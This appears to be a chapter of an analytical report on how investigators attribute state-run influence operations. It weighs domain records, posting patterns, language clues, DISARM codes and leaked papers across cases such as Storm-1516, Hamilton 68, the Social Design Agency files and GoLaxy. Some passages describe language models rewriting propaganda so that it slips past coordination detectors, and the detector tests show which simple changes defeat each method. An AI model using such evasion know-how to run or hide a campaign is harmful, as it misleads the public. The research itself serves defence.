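Smith and colleagues' own example is fondfbr.ru, which carried a fabricated story about Ukraine deporting children to Spain. The site belongs to the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Yevgeny Prigozhin founded in 2021. The analysts looked up its registration, server and certificates and found four features that they considered suspicious:

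| Feature | Smith and colleagues' reading | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| REG.RU sold the domain | Russian influence operations often use this registrar | It is a major registrar in the site's home country |
| The owner appears as "Private Person" | Unusual for a charity, and may conceal the owner | This is the usual entry when an individual registers a .ru domain |
| About 1,700 other sites use its IP address | Suggests infrastructure for coordinated operations | Cheap shared hosting looks like this |
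| Let's Encrypt issues a new certificate about every 90 days | Suggests a preference for anonymity | The service is free, hundreds of millions of sites use it, and its standard certificates last 90 days |

Smith and colleagues concede that these features "can appear in many benign setups" and that none proves anything alone. But they argue that the combination increases confidence that the domain is part of a coordinated operation, especially given the link to Prigozhin.

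Together, these clues strengthen the case for an influence operation only if each is more common among influence operations' websites than among those of small Russian organisations. The report doesn't compare the two, and there is little reason to expect much difference. Suppose, generously, that each of the four features is 1.2 times as common among influence sites, and that they are independent. Together they would roughly double the odds of an influence operation. An investigator who started with a probability of 1 percent would raise it to about 2 percent.

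Even that claim is too strong, because the features aren't independent. Someone who buys a cheap hosting package from a Russian registrar is likely to get a shared address and a free certificate with it, so one ordinary purchase could explain most of the supposed pattern. The report's summary table also counts the certificates twice, in separate rows that both treat them as signs that someone wanted anonymity. And if sharing that IP address were evidence of coordination, it would be equally good evidence against the other 1,700 sites that use it.

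The foundation's public identity is much better evidence of who is behind fondfbr.ru. It presents the site as its own, and the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti* reported in 2021 that Prigozhin had set up the foundation. The technical findings add almost nothing to this, though they could have if, say, the site had shared a tracking code or a private server with another outlet that denied any connection.

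### Storm-1516 and the CopyCop websites

VIGINUM's 2025 report on Storm-1516, which its parent body SGDSN published, contains several overlaps of this stronger kind. Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian operation that spreads staged videos and other fabrications, often claiming that Volodymyr Zelensky has bought luxury property. VIGINUM analysed 77 of its campaigns between August 2023 and March 2025. Many first appeared on or spread through CopyCop, a network of fake news sites that mainly publishes press articles rewritten by AI. VIGINUM linked at least 293 sites to the network.

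The attribution starts from sites that John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who moved to Russia in 2016, acknowledged as his own. One sold computer equipment. Another, falconeye.tech, promoted his professional work and shared an IP address with infosindependants.fr, a fake French news site that was the first to publish an invented interview about Paris renaming a bridge in honour of the Red Army. At least ten other sites linked to Dougan also used that address. This is much stronger evidence than fondfbr.ru's address, because Dougan's own business page was among the sites sharing the address. Registration dates are further evidence of a link, with at least 84 fake news domains registered on 10 May 2024 alone. Recorded Future (2024), a security company, also reported strong infrastructure ties between CopyCop and DCWeekly, a site that Dougan operated.

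Some of the published links are weaker. Before the 2024 French elections, a copy of the governing coalition's website offered voters a €100 "Macron bonus". VIGINUM attributed the copy to CopyCop's operators with high confidence and noted that Microsoft and Recorded Future had reached the same conclusion. As technical evidence, it listed two IP addresses that the site shared with a fake Berlin newspaper and said they were close to those of another CopyCop site. But neighbouring addresses often belong to one hosting company with many customers. VIGINUM's note also doesn't give the number of unrelated sites on the two shared addresses, which readers would need to judge the match.

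Still, the report prints addresses, dates and links to archived pages, so other investigators can check much of it. Publishing these details may also help operators avoid detection. VIGINUM found that since January 2024 the operators had stopped making mistakes that earlier public reports had described. They increasingly hid their servers behind Cloudflare, rented space on shared servers, and gave nearly every site a different design. Some patterns remained. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* identified 35 new sites registered on one day in January 2025 and assessed where they were almost certainly hosted, although Cloudflare shielded most of them.

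### Hidden, resold and planted infrastructure

Cloudflare sits between a website and its visitors, so an address lookup returns Cloudflare's server instead of the site's own. Two sites can both use Cloudflare without being otherwise connected. Hosting companies also rent capacity from one another. Recorded Future (2025) describes a German company, aurologic, that carried traffic for several hosts linked to Russian infrastructure. Two sites traced back to such a company may have only a supplier in common.

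Ownership records for these networks can also mislead. Recorded Future (2025) reported that the hosting company Stark Industries kept its servers running under other legal and network identities after the EU sanctioned it. Qurium (2024) found that the Russian Doppelganger campaign used hosts that accepted cryptocurrency and also served ordinary cybercriminals. If a campaign shares a server with a fraudster, it may therefore show only that both wanted a host that does little to check its customers.

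Even a small cluster of sites on shared servers can include unrelated ones. VIGINUM traced a group of sites around the Russian nationalist Aleksandr Dugin to a few IP addresses and also found several private companies' websites there, which it could not explain. Dougan used to host a site for Mike Jones, another American living in Russia. The two later fell out, and Dougan said that some of the network's domains belonged to Jones, who has since debunked several Storm-1516 stories. Because both men had used the same server, finding the domains on it would not have shown whose they were.

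Someone could also plant these clues to frame a rival. Anyone can copy a rival's analytics code from a page's source or enter the rival's name when registering a domain. Putting a fake site on the rival's private server is much harder because it requires access to the server. Investigators should give most weight to overlaps that an outsider couldn't have created, and to those archived before anyone had a reason to frame the suspect.

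### From the websites to the sponsor

VIGINUM concluded that Dougan registers and maintains the CopyCop sites. That doesn't establish that he makes the videos they spread, or who pays for the work. Other groups also use the network, so an article's appearance on a CopyCop site doesn't identify the client behind it. For example, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which owns fondfbr.ru, publishes some of its "investigations" on CopyCop sites.

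According to documents that *The Washington Post* obtained from a European intelligence service, Yury Khoroshenky financed and coordinated Storm-1516. He is allegedly an officer in Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russian military intelligence. VIGINUM found further connections between Khoroshenky and Dougan's associates, but could not confirm that either he or the unit was directly involved. Its summary calls him only "a potential officer". The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025), published the same day as VIGINUM's report, went further and described Storm-1516 as created by Russia as part of its information war.

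Later accounts link the campaign to the GRU more firmly. *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* reports that VIGINUM now believes the GRU is running it. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*, citing Bloomberg's account of Ukrainian intelligence research, reports that Unit 29155 paid for the network's servers. If that is right, the payments connect the sites to a sponsor, which matching domains alone could not do.

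## Posting patterns and language as evidence

Anyone can look up a website's registration and hosting, but an X or Telegram account has no public record of that kind. When an operation runs only on social media, outsiders have to rely on when the accounts post, what they share and how they write. These patterns can show quite convincingly that accounts belong together, but they are much weaker evidence of who runs them.

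### Measuring coordination

To find coordinated accounts, researchers usually compare what each account did. They might list the links each account shared, connect any two accounts with unusually many in common, and treat tight clusters in the resulting network as suspect. The method's central assumption, according to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a review of research on online deception, is that genuine users act with some individuality. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) also matched Telegram channels by text and timing, connecting those that posted the same text within an hour, or that posted in the same two-minute intervals more often than their activity would predict.

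That prediction is the chance baseline, and it is easy to set too low. A day has 720 two-minute intervals. If one account posts in 60 of them and another in 48, both at random, they should post in the same interval about 60 × 48 / 720 = 4 times, so 20 coincidences would look suspicious. But if both accounts post only during the same 12 waking hours, the expected number doubles to 8. If both also cover football, and each makes 30 of its posts during the same two-hour match, it rises to about 17, and 20 coincidences would not be unusual.

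Busy accounts also have more matching posts simply because they post more. Antonakaki and Ioannidis therefore divided the number of matching posts by the square root of the product of the two channels' post counts. Two news channels with 400 posts each and 40 matches would score 0.1, while two campaign channels with 30 posts each and 12 matches would score 0.4. Before this adjustment, large genuine channels ranked above the campaigns the researchers were trying to find.

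Comparing more pairs of channels also produces more chance matches. The 195 channels form 18,915 pairs, so if a certain level of similarity arises by chance in one pair in a thousand, about 19 pairs will reach it without any coordination.

Some coordination is also innocent, as *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out. Fans agree to post a hashtag at midnight, and charities give supporters a text to paste. News outlets publish matching text without any agreement because they carry the same agency report. Smith and colleagues describe how at least 17 Kremlin-linked outlets published a false story about Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers attacking each other. Lenta.ru, Rambler.ru and a third site ran the same text and picture at the same time, which Smith and colleagues interpret as a sign of centralised publishing software. Ordinary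 syndication would look the same, and Lenta.ru and Rambler have the same owner. More oddly, the news agency TASS ran the story before its supposed source, the propagandist Andrey Marochko, posted it on Telegram, though Marochko may have spoken to TASS first.

### Reposts within three minutes

In the Ukrainian corruption case, Smith and colleagues call reposts within one to three minutes a strong indicator of automation, and say they appeared in a subset of 50 incidents. The study they cite, *How Russian Propaganda Speculates on the Topic of Corruption in Ukraine* (Centre for Strategic Communications and Information Security, 2024), found coordinated posts or comments in 50 incidents, but reports the interval of one to three minutes for only one network of channels, supposedly local to Zaporizhzhia and Dnipro.

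Fast reposts aren't rare on Telegram. In the data that Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected, one forward in ten came within about two minutes of the original. Many of their channels were pro-Russian, so some of those forwards may have been coordinated, but a single fast repost is still weak evidence of coordination. If five channels acted independently and each had a 10 percent chance of reposting that fast, all five would do so for only one post in 100,000, though a dramatic story speeds up every channel at once. The Ukrainian network usually reposted within three minutes, and that regularity is better evidence than a single fast repost.

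The Centre for Strategic Communications and Information Security also published a stronger clue, though it apparently didn't notice all of it. Three channels that simultaneously reposted the same items had almost identical subscriber numbers. The web addresses of those posts end in 46394, 46396 and 46401. Telegram numbers a channel's posts in sequence, so after more than 46,000 posts the three channels were within seven of each other. Independent channels are unlikely to match that closely, but one operator or program posting to all three could easily produce the match.

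The case also includes 19 comments that 11 accounts left under posts by Ukrainian media such as TSN and Hromadske. The comments accused Zelensky and the United States of making money from stolen military supplies. According to Smith and colleagues, they matched templates from the Digital Army of Russia. The 2024 study reports both the comments and the templates but doesn't report a match. Readers would need to see them side by side to judge.

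Detector Media's *The “Digital army of Russia” spreads fake comments* describes a Telegram channel whose administrators tell subscribers in Russia which Ukrainian channels to comment on and which emotions to provoke, such as panic or helplessness. That is organised deception, but Detector Media does not report who, if anyone, pays or instructs the administrators.

| Evidence | Coordination | Russian state role |
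|---|---|---|
| One network usually reposts within 1–3 minutes | Good evidence, because it is regular | None |
| Three channels have nearly equal subscriber and post counts | Strong evidence | None |
| 11 accounts leave 19 similar comments | Good evidence | None |
| The comments match Digital Army templates | Strong evidence, if the match holds | Links the commenters to a pro-Russian group, but not to the state |
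| Ukrainian intelligence services list some channels as Russian | None | Direct evidence, but readers can't check its basis |

The last row is the main evidence connecting the fake-Ukrainian channels to Russia. The 2024 study determined their affiliation from lists kept by Ukraine's military intelligence and security services, along with data from other organisations. Those services may well be right, since they have better access than most researchers, but they belong to a country at war with Russia. The posting patterns provide no further evidence of the connection.

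### The DISARM catalogue

To compare operations, analysts often label what each one did with codes from DISARM, an open catalogue of about 391 behaviours. It distinguishes an operation's goals (tactics), the general ways of pursuing them (techniques), and the exact way someone carried out a technique (procedures). In an example from Smith and colleagues, the tactic is spreading disinformation about a battle, and the technique is passing off video-game footage as news. The procedure would include the game's graphics settings, any modifications, and how the clip reached the mainstream media.

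Researchers used DISARM to code a 2022 campaign claiming that Poland planned to annex western Ukraine. Pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated forged photos of billboards showing a Polish general, which received the code T0086.003, "Deceptively Edit Images". A clip of the Polish president, Andrzej Duda, talking about friendship between the two countries was presented as evidence of an invasion plan, so it received T0023.001, "Reframe Context". Other analysts can search for operations with the same codes.

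Smith and colleagues hope that such coding will expose "operational fingerprints", but a technique can't identify an actor as a fingerprint does, because many actors use the same ones. Partisan bloggers, for example, reframe context every day. Suppose 80 percent of Russian operations edit images deceptively, and so do 80 percent of Chinese, Iranian and purely domestic ones. Deceptive editing then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so finding it doesn't change the odds of who ran the operation. Finding ten such techniques doesn't change them either.

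Procedures can be more distinctive than techniques. If two campaigns forge letters from the same template, with the same mistake in the letterhead, the shared mistake would be real evidence of a link, at least until someone publishes it and others can copy it. Techniques would be more useful as evidence if analysts knew how often each actor uses them. But analysts would have to take those frequencies from already attributed operations, so any errors in those attributions would carry over into new cases. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural evidence alone "rarely confirms attribution".

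### Translation errors and working hours

Language can suggest where a writer comes from, as "the Svetofor coalition" did in the Burke Institute case. The followers of the Digital Army of Russia put their comments through translation software, and Detector Media found typical errors in the resulting Ukrainian. Traces of Russian in a supposedly local comment are much less informative in Ukraine, where millions of people grew up speaking Russian, than they would be in Portugal.

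Words operators use among themselves are better evidence because they aren't meant for the audience. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese while producing comments and cartoons about American trade and technology policy. One called the social media accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. Others asked for risk assessments of protests and petitioning, in terms typical of China's public security system. OpenAI judged that the accounts likely originated in China, but the vocabulary didn't show which institution was behind them.

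Working hours are a weaker clue. If accounts post from nine to six Moscow time and stop on Russian public holidays, their operators may have office jobs in Russia. The holidays help narrow down the location because the hours alone fit Istanbul and Nairobi equally well, just as Beijing's fit Manila and Taipei. But software can post at any hour. *Digital occupation* (2025), a joint study by DFRLab and the company OpenMinds, examined 3,634 automated accounts that posted pro-Russian comments on Telegram channels, including channels for occupied parts of Ukraine, and found that their posting hours did not differ significantly from those of real users. The occupied areas also run on Moscow time, so office workers in Moscow and local residents would keep similar hours anyway.

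Reused phrases exposed this network more clearly. Of about 316,000 comments on channels for the occupied territories, only a third were unique, and one message appeared 103 times. One account posted 1,391 comments in a day. On 3 September 2024, 124 accounts stopped posting, and within three days 159 new ones had started, presumably to replace accounts that Telegram had removed. This is good evidence that someone ran the accounts together. DFRLab also treats them as part of Russia's occupation strategy. The messages fit that strategy closely, but they don't show who employed the operators or commissioned the work.

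The study also selected accounts partly because they posted unusually often or repeated identical comments, so it can't show how many operations avoid doing either.

According to DFRLab, operators often have a language model rewrite one message into hundreds of versions, which removes the copied phrases. Some of the results were strange, and a few were accidentally anti-Russian. Translation errors used to point to the operator's language, but odd wording of this sort points to the software. A good AI translation may leave neither kind of clue. An operator can also ask a model to imitate the mistakes of another country's speakers, so AI makes language clues easier to fake as well as to hide.

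### When every post is worded differently

Researchers rarely have a full list of the accounts in a real operation, so they can't tell how many a detector missed. Antonakaki and Ioannidis therefore created fake channels of their own. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 Telegram channels that covered the wars involving Israel, Gaza and Iran in 2025. They then inserted 5 to 20 fake channels into copies of this data, without posting anything on Telegram. A language model wrote both the fake channels' ordinary posts and their posts pushing a fictional claim.

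Each score below is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen campaign channel above a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| What the detector compares | Conditions that suit it | After a simple change |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts: 1 | Each channel rewords the post: 0.36–0.53 |
| Links | Every post carries the same link: 1 | No link: no better than guessing |
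| Timing | All channels post within five minutes: 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
| Overlapping words | Reworded claims with distinctive names: 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims without names: 0.74–0.80 |
| Meaning | Four campaign posts a day: 1 | One vague post a day: 0.87–0.94 |

The detector that compares meaning turns each post into a set of numbers, and posts with similar meanings get similar numbers even in different languages. It found campaigns just as easily when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. Translation may therefore do more to hide an operation's origin than to hide its coordination.

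In the tests where it scored lowest, that detector would be of little use to an investigator, even though its scores were still 0.87 to 0.94. On average, no more than one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign. In the hardest test, finding eight of the ten campaign channels meant also flagging 16.6 percent of the genuine ones. With 195 genuine channels, that is about 32, so four in five of the flagged channels would be genuine.

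The errors also fell unevenly across groups. In that test the detector flagged 27 percent of the channels aligned with Iran and none of the Israeli ones. But during the first two weeks of the Iran–Israel war, the detector that compares words flagged five of only eight Israeli channels. Both detectors tended to pick out communities whose outlets relay the same material, whatever their politics.

These campaigns were simpler than real ones in some respects. For instance, the fake channels had only two weeks of history, while investigators of real campaigns can often use an account's past. Real operators might also be cleverer. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *IO Factory* that AI-run accounts could keep distinct voices and join a conversation at different moments while still pushing one narrative. The paper simulates such campaigns but does not test whether detectors can find them.

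In a second experiment, Antonakaki and Ioannidis placed campaigns in a simulated Telegram where a language model also wrote the posts of most ordinary channels. Every detector failed because the ordinary channels scored about 40 times as high for similarity as real ones do, so the campaigns no longer stood out. If more real people let the same few models write their posts, the similarity expected by chance on actual platforms will rise too, though probably not by that much.

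Some ordinary simulated channels also restated the campaign's claims. These channels made up 11 of the roughly 65 that the detector wrongly flagged in two runs. People influenced by a successful operation can therefore look like its staff.

### Two operations with the same pictures

One X account in the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign posted a ChatGPT-generated cartoon of Donald Trump. The same account had also posted images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, that accounts in an earlier operation had already shared. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) describes that earlier operation, which also originated in China and attacked Marcos, among others. The operation's name combines China's "nine-dash line" claim in the South China Sea with the em dashes in its posts. OpenAI said the overlap reinforced its impression of connected Chinese activity on X but was "insufficient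 to conclusively establish a connection between the two operations".

This was the right call, because the images were public and another Chinese contractor or a Filipino opponent of Marcos could have copied them. Chinese operations also recycle a lot of material. "Nine-emdash Line" itself shared videos that researchers had already found in another operation. Its accounts also resembled those of Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network, although OpenAI found no technical links between the two. If recycled material were enough to merge operations, most of the Chinese networks on X would be classified as one.

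OpenAI connected "Tech and Tariffs" to a different set of X accounts, which falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. These accounts repeatedly amplified the campaign's posts, and accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. OpenAI looked at everyone who had quoted that post and found that all of them appeared fake, with late-2025 creation dates and few or no followers. This check provided a rough baseline for judging the overlap, which would have been weak evidence of a connection if dozens of ordinary users had also quoted the post.

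OpenAI judged that the two groups were likely part of one network. But two clients could have hired the same amplification service, so the groups may have had different sponsors. OpenAI was also the target of the false claims, so outside confirmation would be useful.

### The Hamilton 68 dispute

Hamilton 68 was a public dashboard that the Alliance for Securing Democracy ran from August 2017. It tracked posts from about 600 Twitter accounts as a guide to Russian influence operations, but it didn't name the accounts. News organisations cited it often, sometimes as evidence that Russian bots were promoting a topic.

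Twitter's staff were able to check the accounts on the Hamilton 68 dashboard's list because, according to InfluenceWatch, they had worked out the list from the dashboard's requests for Twitter data. Yoel Roth, a Twitter executive, told colleagues this in October 2017, but the public learned of it only in January 2023, when the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal emails in the Twitter Files. Twitter's staff had concluded that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". Taibbi wrote that, apart from a few accounts belonging to RT, the list consisted mostly of ordinary Americans, Canadians and Britons, and he called the project a scam. Roth had wanted to denounce the dashboard, but according to The Federalist's *Twitter, Media and Democrats Are All Guilty in the Hamilton 68 Scandal* (2023), Twitter held back for strategic reasons.

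ASD replied with a *Fact Sheet* that described the accounts as linked "wittingly or unwittingly" to Russian influence activities. The fact sheet said the critics had disregarded ASD's published methodology and Twitter's own data. *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* does say that Russia did not directly control all the accounts. It also says that the list drew on three networks, one of them derived from openly pro-Russian users, and that the method was meant to study the network as a whole, not individuals. Taibbi called the reply "embarrassing" and complained that ASD had ignored questions before publication.

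The caveat is a fair answer to the charge that ASD passed off every account as a Russian agent. It also means that journalists who wrote about "Russian bots" went beyond what the dashboard claimed. But if most of the accounts belonged to conservative Americans, the network's combined posts would mainly show what conservative Americans were discussing that week. To find a Russian contribution, ASD would have needed to compare those posts with posts by similar Americans who had no connection to Russian material.

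The word "unwittingly" makes this even harder, because someone can qualify just by holding views that Russian outlets also promote. Twitter's verdict is limited too, because it concerned whether the accounts were Russian or automated, and a real American can repeat Russian propaganda. But finding that Americans repeat it would be evidence about the propaganda's audience, and the dashboard was presented as a way to track the operations.

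Outsiders could not test any of this while the list was secret. ASD closed the dashboard in December 2018 and turned to official and state-backed accounts from Russia, China and Iran. Nobody has to infer those accounts' government ties from their posts.

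## Leaked documents and court filings as evidence

The hypothetical Moscow marketing firm's servers and posting patterns would not have shown whether it had a state contract, but the contract itself would. Internal papers can also show who worked on an operation, what they were told to do and who approved the work. But someone may have forged the papers, and even genuine ones can contain lies.

| Paper | What a genuine copy supports | What it leaves open |
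|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Someone offered or wanted to do the work | Whether anyone approved it or carried it out |
| Meeting notes | Who gave instructions, if the note-taker was accurate | Whether staff followed them |
| Invoice | A supplier billed for a particular job | Whether the customer paid, and with whose money |
| Results report | What the contractor told its client | Whether it was true |

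The Belgium-based site golos.eu appears in leaked papers from Pravfond, a Russian foundation, according to the Kyiv Post. The site's deputy editor denied any ties to the Kremlin and said someone had probably applied for funding in its name. The editor had an obvious motive to deny ties, but a fraudulent application could look just like an honest one in Pravfond's files. A bank transfer to the site's own account would be much harder to attribute to an impostor.

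### The Social Design Agency files

The Social Design Agency (SDA), a public relations firm in Moscow, helped run Doppelganger, a campaign that published pro-Russian articles on copies of news sites such as *Der Spiegel* and *The Washington Post*. Platforms and researchers had been reporting on the campaign since 2022, and in September 2024 many of the firm's documents became public in two batches. In the US Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), an FBI agent asked a court for permission to seize 32 domains and attached a selection of SDA documents. Later that month, *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) described a larger leak of thousands of files, which Delfi Estonia and three German news organisations had obtained.

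Delfi Estonia later received several dozen more files, which Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (May 2026) reported on in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*.

Papers like these could plausibly be forged, because SDA's own staff forged documents. One leaked file, a "Register of Fakes and Doppelgangers", lists 73 pieces of disinformation.

Investigators often start with a file's metadata, which records when the file was created and on whose computer. Laine and colleagues used it to date one strategy paper to May 2023. But metadata is easy to edit, so this check mostly catches careless forgers.

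Matches with known events are better evidence if the document contains something a forger could not have read in the news. In September 2025 someone left pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. The 2026 leak included a report on the operation with previously unpublished photos of the heads taken before the attack, so whoever compiled the report must have had access to the attackers' pictures. A Serbian court had separately convicted three men of the attack and found that Russian intelligence directed them. The leaked files point instead to SDA and Russia's Presidential Administration, and the photos don't show which of these bodies gave the order.

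Leaked documents are hard to confirm independently. According to Laine and Morozova, the FBI's documents correspond with the leaked ones, which would be strong support if the FBI and the reporters had obtained their copies by separate routes. RFE/RL reported that an anonymous source told the reporters someone had hacked SDA, while the FBI agent wrote only that the bureau had obtained its copies lawfully, before June 2024. If both sets came from the same hack, the match shows that nobody altered the shared pages afterwards, but not that they were genuine to begin with. European intelligence sources also told journalists that the leak was authentic, according to Ukrinform's *Putin’s troll factory leak exposes Russian campaign to undermine Ukraine, manipulate EU*, but readers can't check their reasons. *The Surkov Leaks* (2019), a study of leaked emails about Russian political subversion in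 Ukraine, is more helpful because its first chapter sets out the case that the emails were real.

The best evidence that the SDA papers are genuine comes from other companies' records. The FBI found that someone had used one device for both an SDA employee's email account and an address belonging to "Journalisten Freikorps", one of Doppelganger's invented media brands. A hacker who planted files on SDA's servers could not easily have created that connection too.

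A leaker can also mislead people by leaving pages out. The chats in the 2026 leak are all shown from the account of one official, Sofia Zakharova, so they leave out conversations that didn't include her. Even a leak of thousands of files can have large gaps. Latvia is the only Baltic state with documents in the 2024 leak, according to EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers. Yet Doppelganger also imitated Delfi, which publishes in all three Baltic countries, so the lack of Estonian files is poor evidence that SDA ignored Estonia.

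### Who gave the orders and who paid

SDA's head, Ilya Gambashidze, took notes on at least 20 meetings at the Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. The notes often mention "SVK", whom the FBI agent identified as Sergei Vladilenovich Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. SVK approved some ideas and sent others back. In July 2022 the group had "initially talked him into five countries", but then he said no, so they decided to concentrate on Germany. Later that month "Sofia", probably Zakharova, told them to create websites for a German audience. A note from January 2023 reads, "They are expecting fake news from us every day."

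This is the sort of evidence needed to classify an operation as "state-ordered" on the scale of state responsibility, because a mere sympathiser would not need an official's permission to choose a country.

The identification of SVK rests on initials, a first name and context. The 2026 chats support it, because Zakharova writes in them that she is waiting for "the go-ahead from SVK". She also demands to know why Gambashidze took notes at closed-door meetings, and an official would be unlikely to complain about that if someone else had invented the notes. This evidence counts only if the second leak is genuine, though the complaint would be a subtle detail for a forger to invent.

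The court filing is also limited as evidence, because the FBI agent needed to show only probable cause, a far lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and SDA had no chance to dispute the agent's reading. One note records that someone had "reported to the President about the project". The agent took "the President" to mean Vladimir Putin, which seems reasonable, but the note doesn't establish that Putin ordered the project.

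The papers proved less about budgets. The FBI found at least 27 invoices for translation, worth thousands of dollars. The file names on one, dated 18 December 2023, matched articles on fake *Washington Post* and Fox News sites, including one about a crumbling "Middle East Coalition of US Allies". This connects SDA's spending to particular forgeries, but it doesn't show where SDA got the money, and the affidavit gives no total for the campaign. The 2026 chats suggest that Zakharova handled funding, which is good evidence that the Kremlin had a say over the money, but they don't show how much it spent.

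Many of the attached documents are proposals. One describes a network of 200 Twitter accounts, four in each US state, that would reach a million subscribers in a year. Another sets out how to target voters in six swing states. These show what SDA wanted to do before the 2024 election, but they aren't evidence that the accounts existed or that anyone followed them. The 2026 files also include a plan, apparently never carried out, to desecrate a Paris monument to Charles de Gaulle using people who would believe they were working for a Ukrainian charity.

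### Boasting to the client

According to a leaked report, SDA's bots posted 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day. SDA had eight staff "commentators", so software would have had to post nearly all of them. One of the firm's own plans set a target of 30,000 comments per country per month, and at that rate SDA would have needed more than 280 countries to reach the total. The two figures may measure different things, or someone may have made up the 33.9 million. CEPA, a Washington think tank, nevertheless repeated it as fact.

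Thomas Rid, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, argues that contractors such as SDA inflate their results for the clients who pay them. Rid studied the documents for *The Lies Russia Tells Itself*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay that Jurecic, Rid and Patja (2024) discussed on a Lawfare podcast. If he is right, the documents are much better evidence of who was responsible than of what the campaign achieved. Gambashidze had little reason to invent an official's instructions in his own notes, but he had a strong incentive to tell that official the campaign was working.

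SDA's measures of success made it easy to claim success. One was the Alternative for Germany party reaching 20 percent in the polls. The firm could hit that target without persuading anybody, because a party can gain support for many reasons unrelated to Russian memes. After far-right parties gained seats in the 2024 European Parliament elections, SDA declared "a serious success of the campaign in social networks".

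SDA used its own exposure as advertising. An internal document lists 15 publications about Doppelganger, from Meta, Microsoft, *Le Monde* and others, as a sign that Western countries were "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project". Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) studied more than 3,000 leaked documents for *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* and concluded that people had overestimated the campaign's impact and that SDA had exploited countermeasures to strengthen its own position. An investigator who calls an operation large and dangerous may therefore help its operators promote it.

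The papers provide some evidence of effect, because admissions of failure are more believable than boasts. SDA warned in one plan that posting links to its own sites in comments was ineffective because platforms treated them as spam. It also noted in its review of the European elections that Giorgia Meloni, a right-wing winner, supported Ukraine. The contractor had nothing obvious to gain from either statement.

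Claims of authorship should be treated with as much suspicion as claims of success. The leaked report attributes the 33.9 million comments to a "Russian Digital Army". This may be another translation of the Digital Army of Russia, the Telegram channel whose followers posted under Ukrainian news. If so, the leak links the channel to a state contractor, which the channel's public posts did not. But SDA might have taken credit for volunteers' work, and payment records or instructions to the channel's administrators would be needed to establish whether it did.

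### The organisation known as Politology

OpenAI linked the fake research centre in Latin America to an organisation known as Politology or La Compania. *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon and Layan, 2026) appears to describe the same organisation as "the Company", a translation of its Spanish name. The Company works in Latin America, associates of Yevgeny Prigozhin used to run it, and the article calls its travelling staff "politologists". The article was published in February 2026 as the first in a series by the journalism group Forbidden Stories and its partners.

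Their reporting was based on 76 internal documents, totalling 1,431 pages in Russian, that someone sent anonymously to the editor of *The Continent*, an African newspaper. The documents include strategic plans, staff biographies, expense records and campaign reports. The reporters compared them with open sources and earlier investigations and consulted European security sources. Some details would be tedious to fake, such as an order for 245 carnations on the first anniversary of Prigozhin's death. Not every match with outside sources helps show that the documents are real. A list of campaigns dated April 2024 mentions racist mugs that the Company had ordered to embarrass a South African opposition party, but a post about the mugs had appeared on X a month earlier, so a forger could have known about them.

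These papers contain far more about money than the SDA affidavit. The Company budgeted about 7.3 million for January to October 2024 (the article gives this in euros in one passage and in dollars in another). It often spent more than $300,000 a month on placing articles, with payments of up to $600 in Benin and $10,000 for an article on Libya.

The evidence of state control is weaker. In a 2023 document, the Company asks Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, to help place an agent in the leadership of a UN mission, which shows cooperation but not control. Unnamed European security sources say the SVR had taken over direct supervision by the end of 2023, but the reporters found it hard to establish a financial link, partly because the Company used cash. The campaign reports also end in 2024, so they can't show who ran the research centre that OpenAI exposed two years later.

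Peruchon and Layan warn that the Company's staff glossed over failures and took credit for other organisations' achievements. The staff claimed a decisive role in creating the alliance of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, though the three military governments had many reasons of their own to cooperate. In Namibia, the Company forged a British letter about secret funding for the opposition and estimated that the story reached 1.7 million people. An official denial followed, so the letter was evidently noticed. The article also says the forgery discredited the opposition, but the Company's own estimate of its reach is weak evidence of that.

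### GoLaxy's AI personas

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to a collection of PDFs in Mandarin, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. The documents came from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. An institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which the state runs, set it up in 2010. Goldstein and Brett Benson, also at Vanderbilt, described the documents in a *New York Times* essay that August, and the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) released nearly 400 pages of them in September.

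The papers describe software that mines social media profiles and creates artificial personas, which adapt their messages to particular audiences and can imitate real people. GoLaxy used tools including DeepSeek's open reasoning model for this, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025).

Accounts of the papers differ on whether these personas were ever used. In the essay, which The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reprinted, Benson and Goldstein wrote that GoLaxy "is already undertaking such operations". The overview of the university's archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*, describes the company as deploying AI-driven propaganda "at scale". Axios reported more cautiously that GoLaxy "seems to be using" generative AI to build operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. According to Defense One (2025), the researchers said the company had launched campaigns against both places and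 spread material with a system called GoPro, but there was no public confirmation that the Chinese government directly controlled the company.

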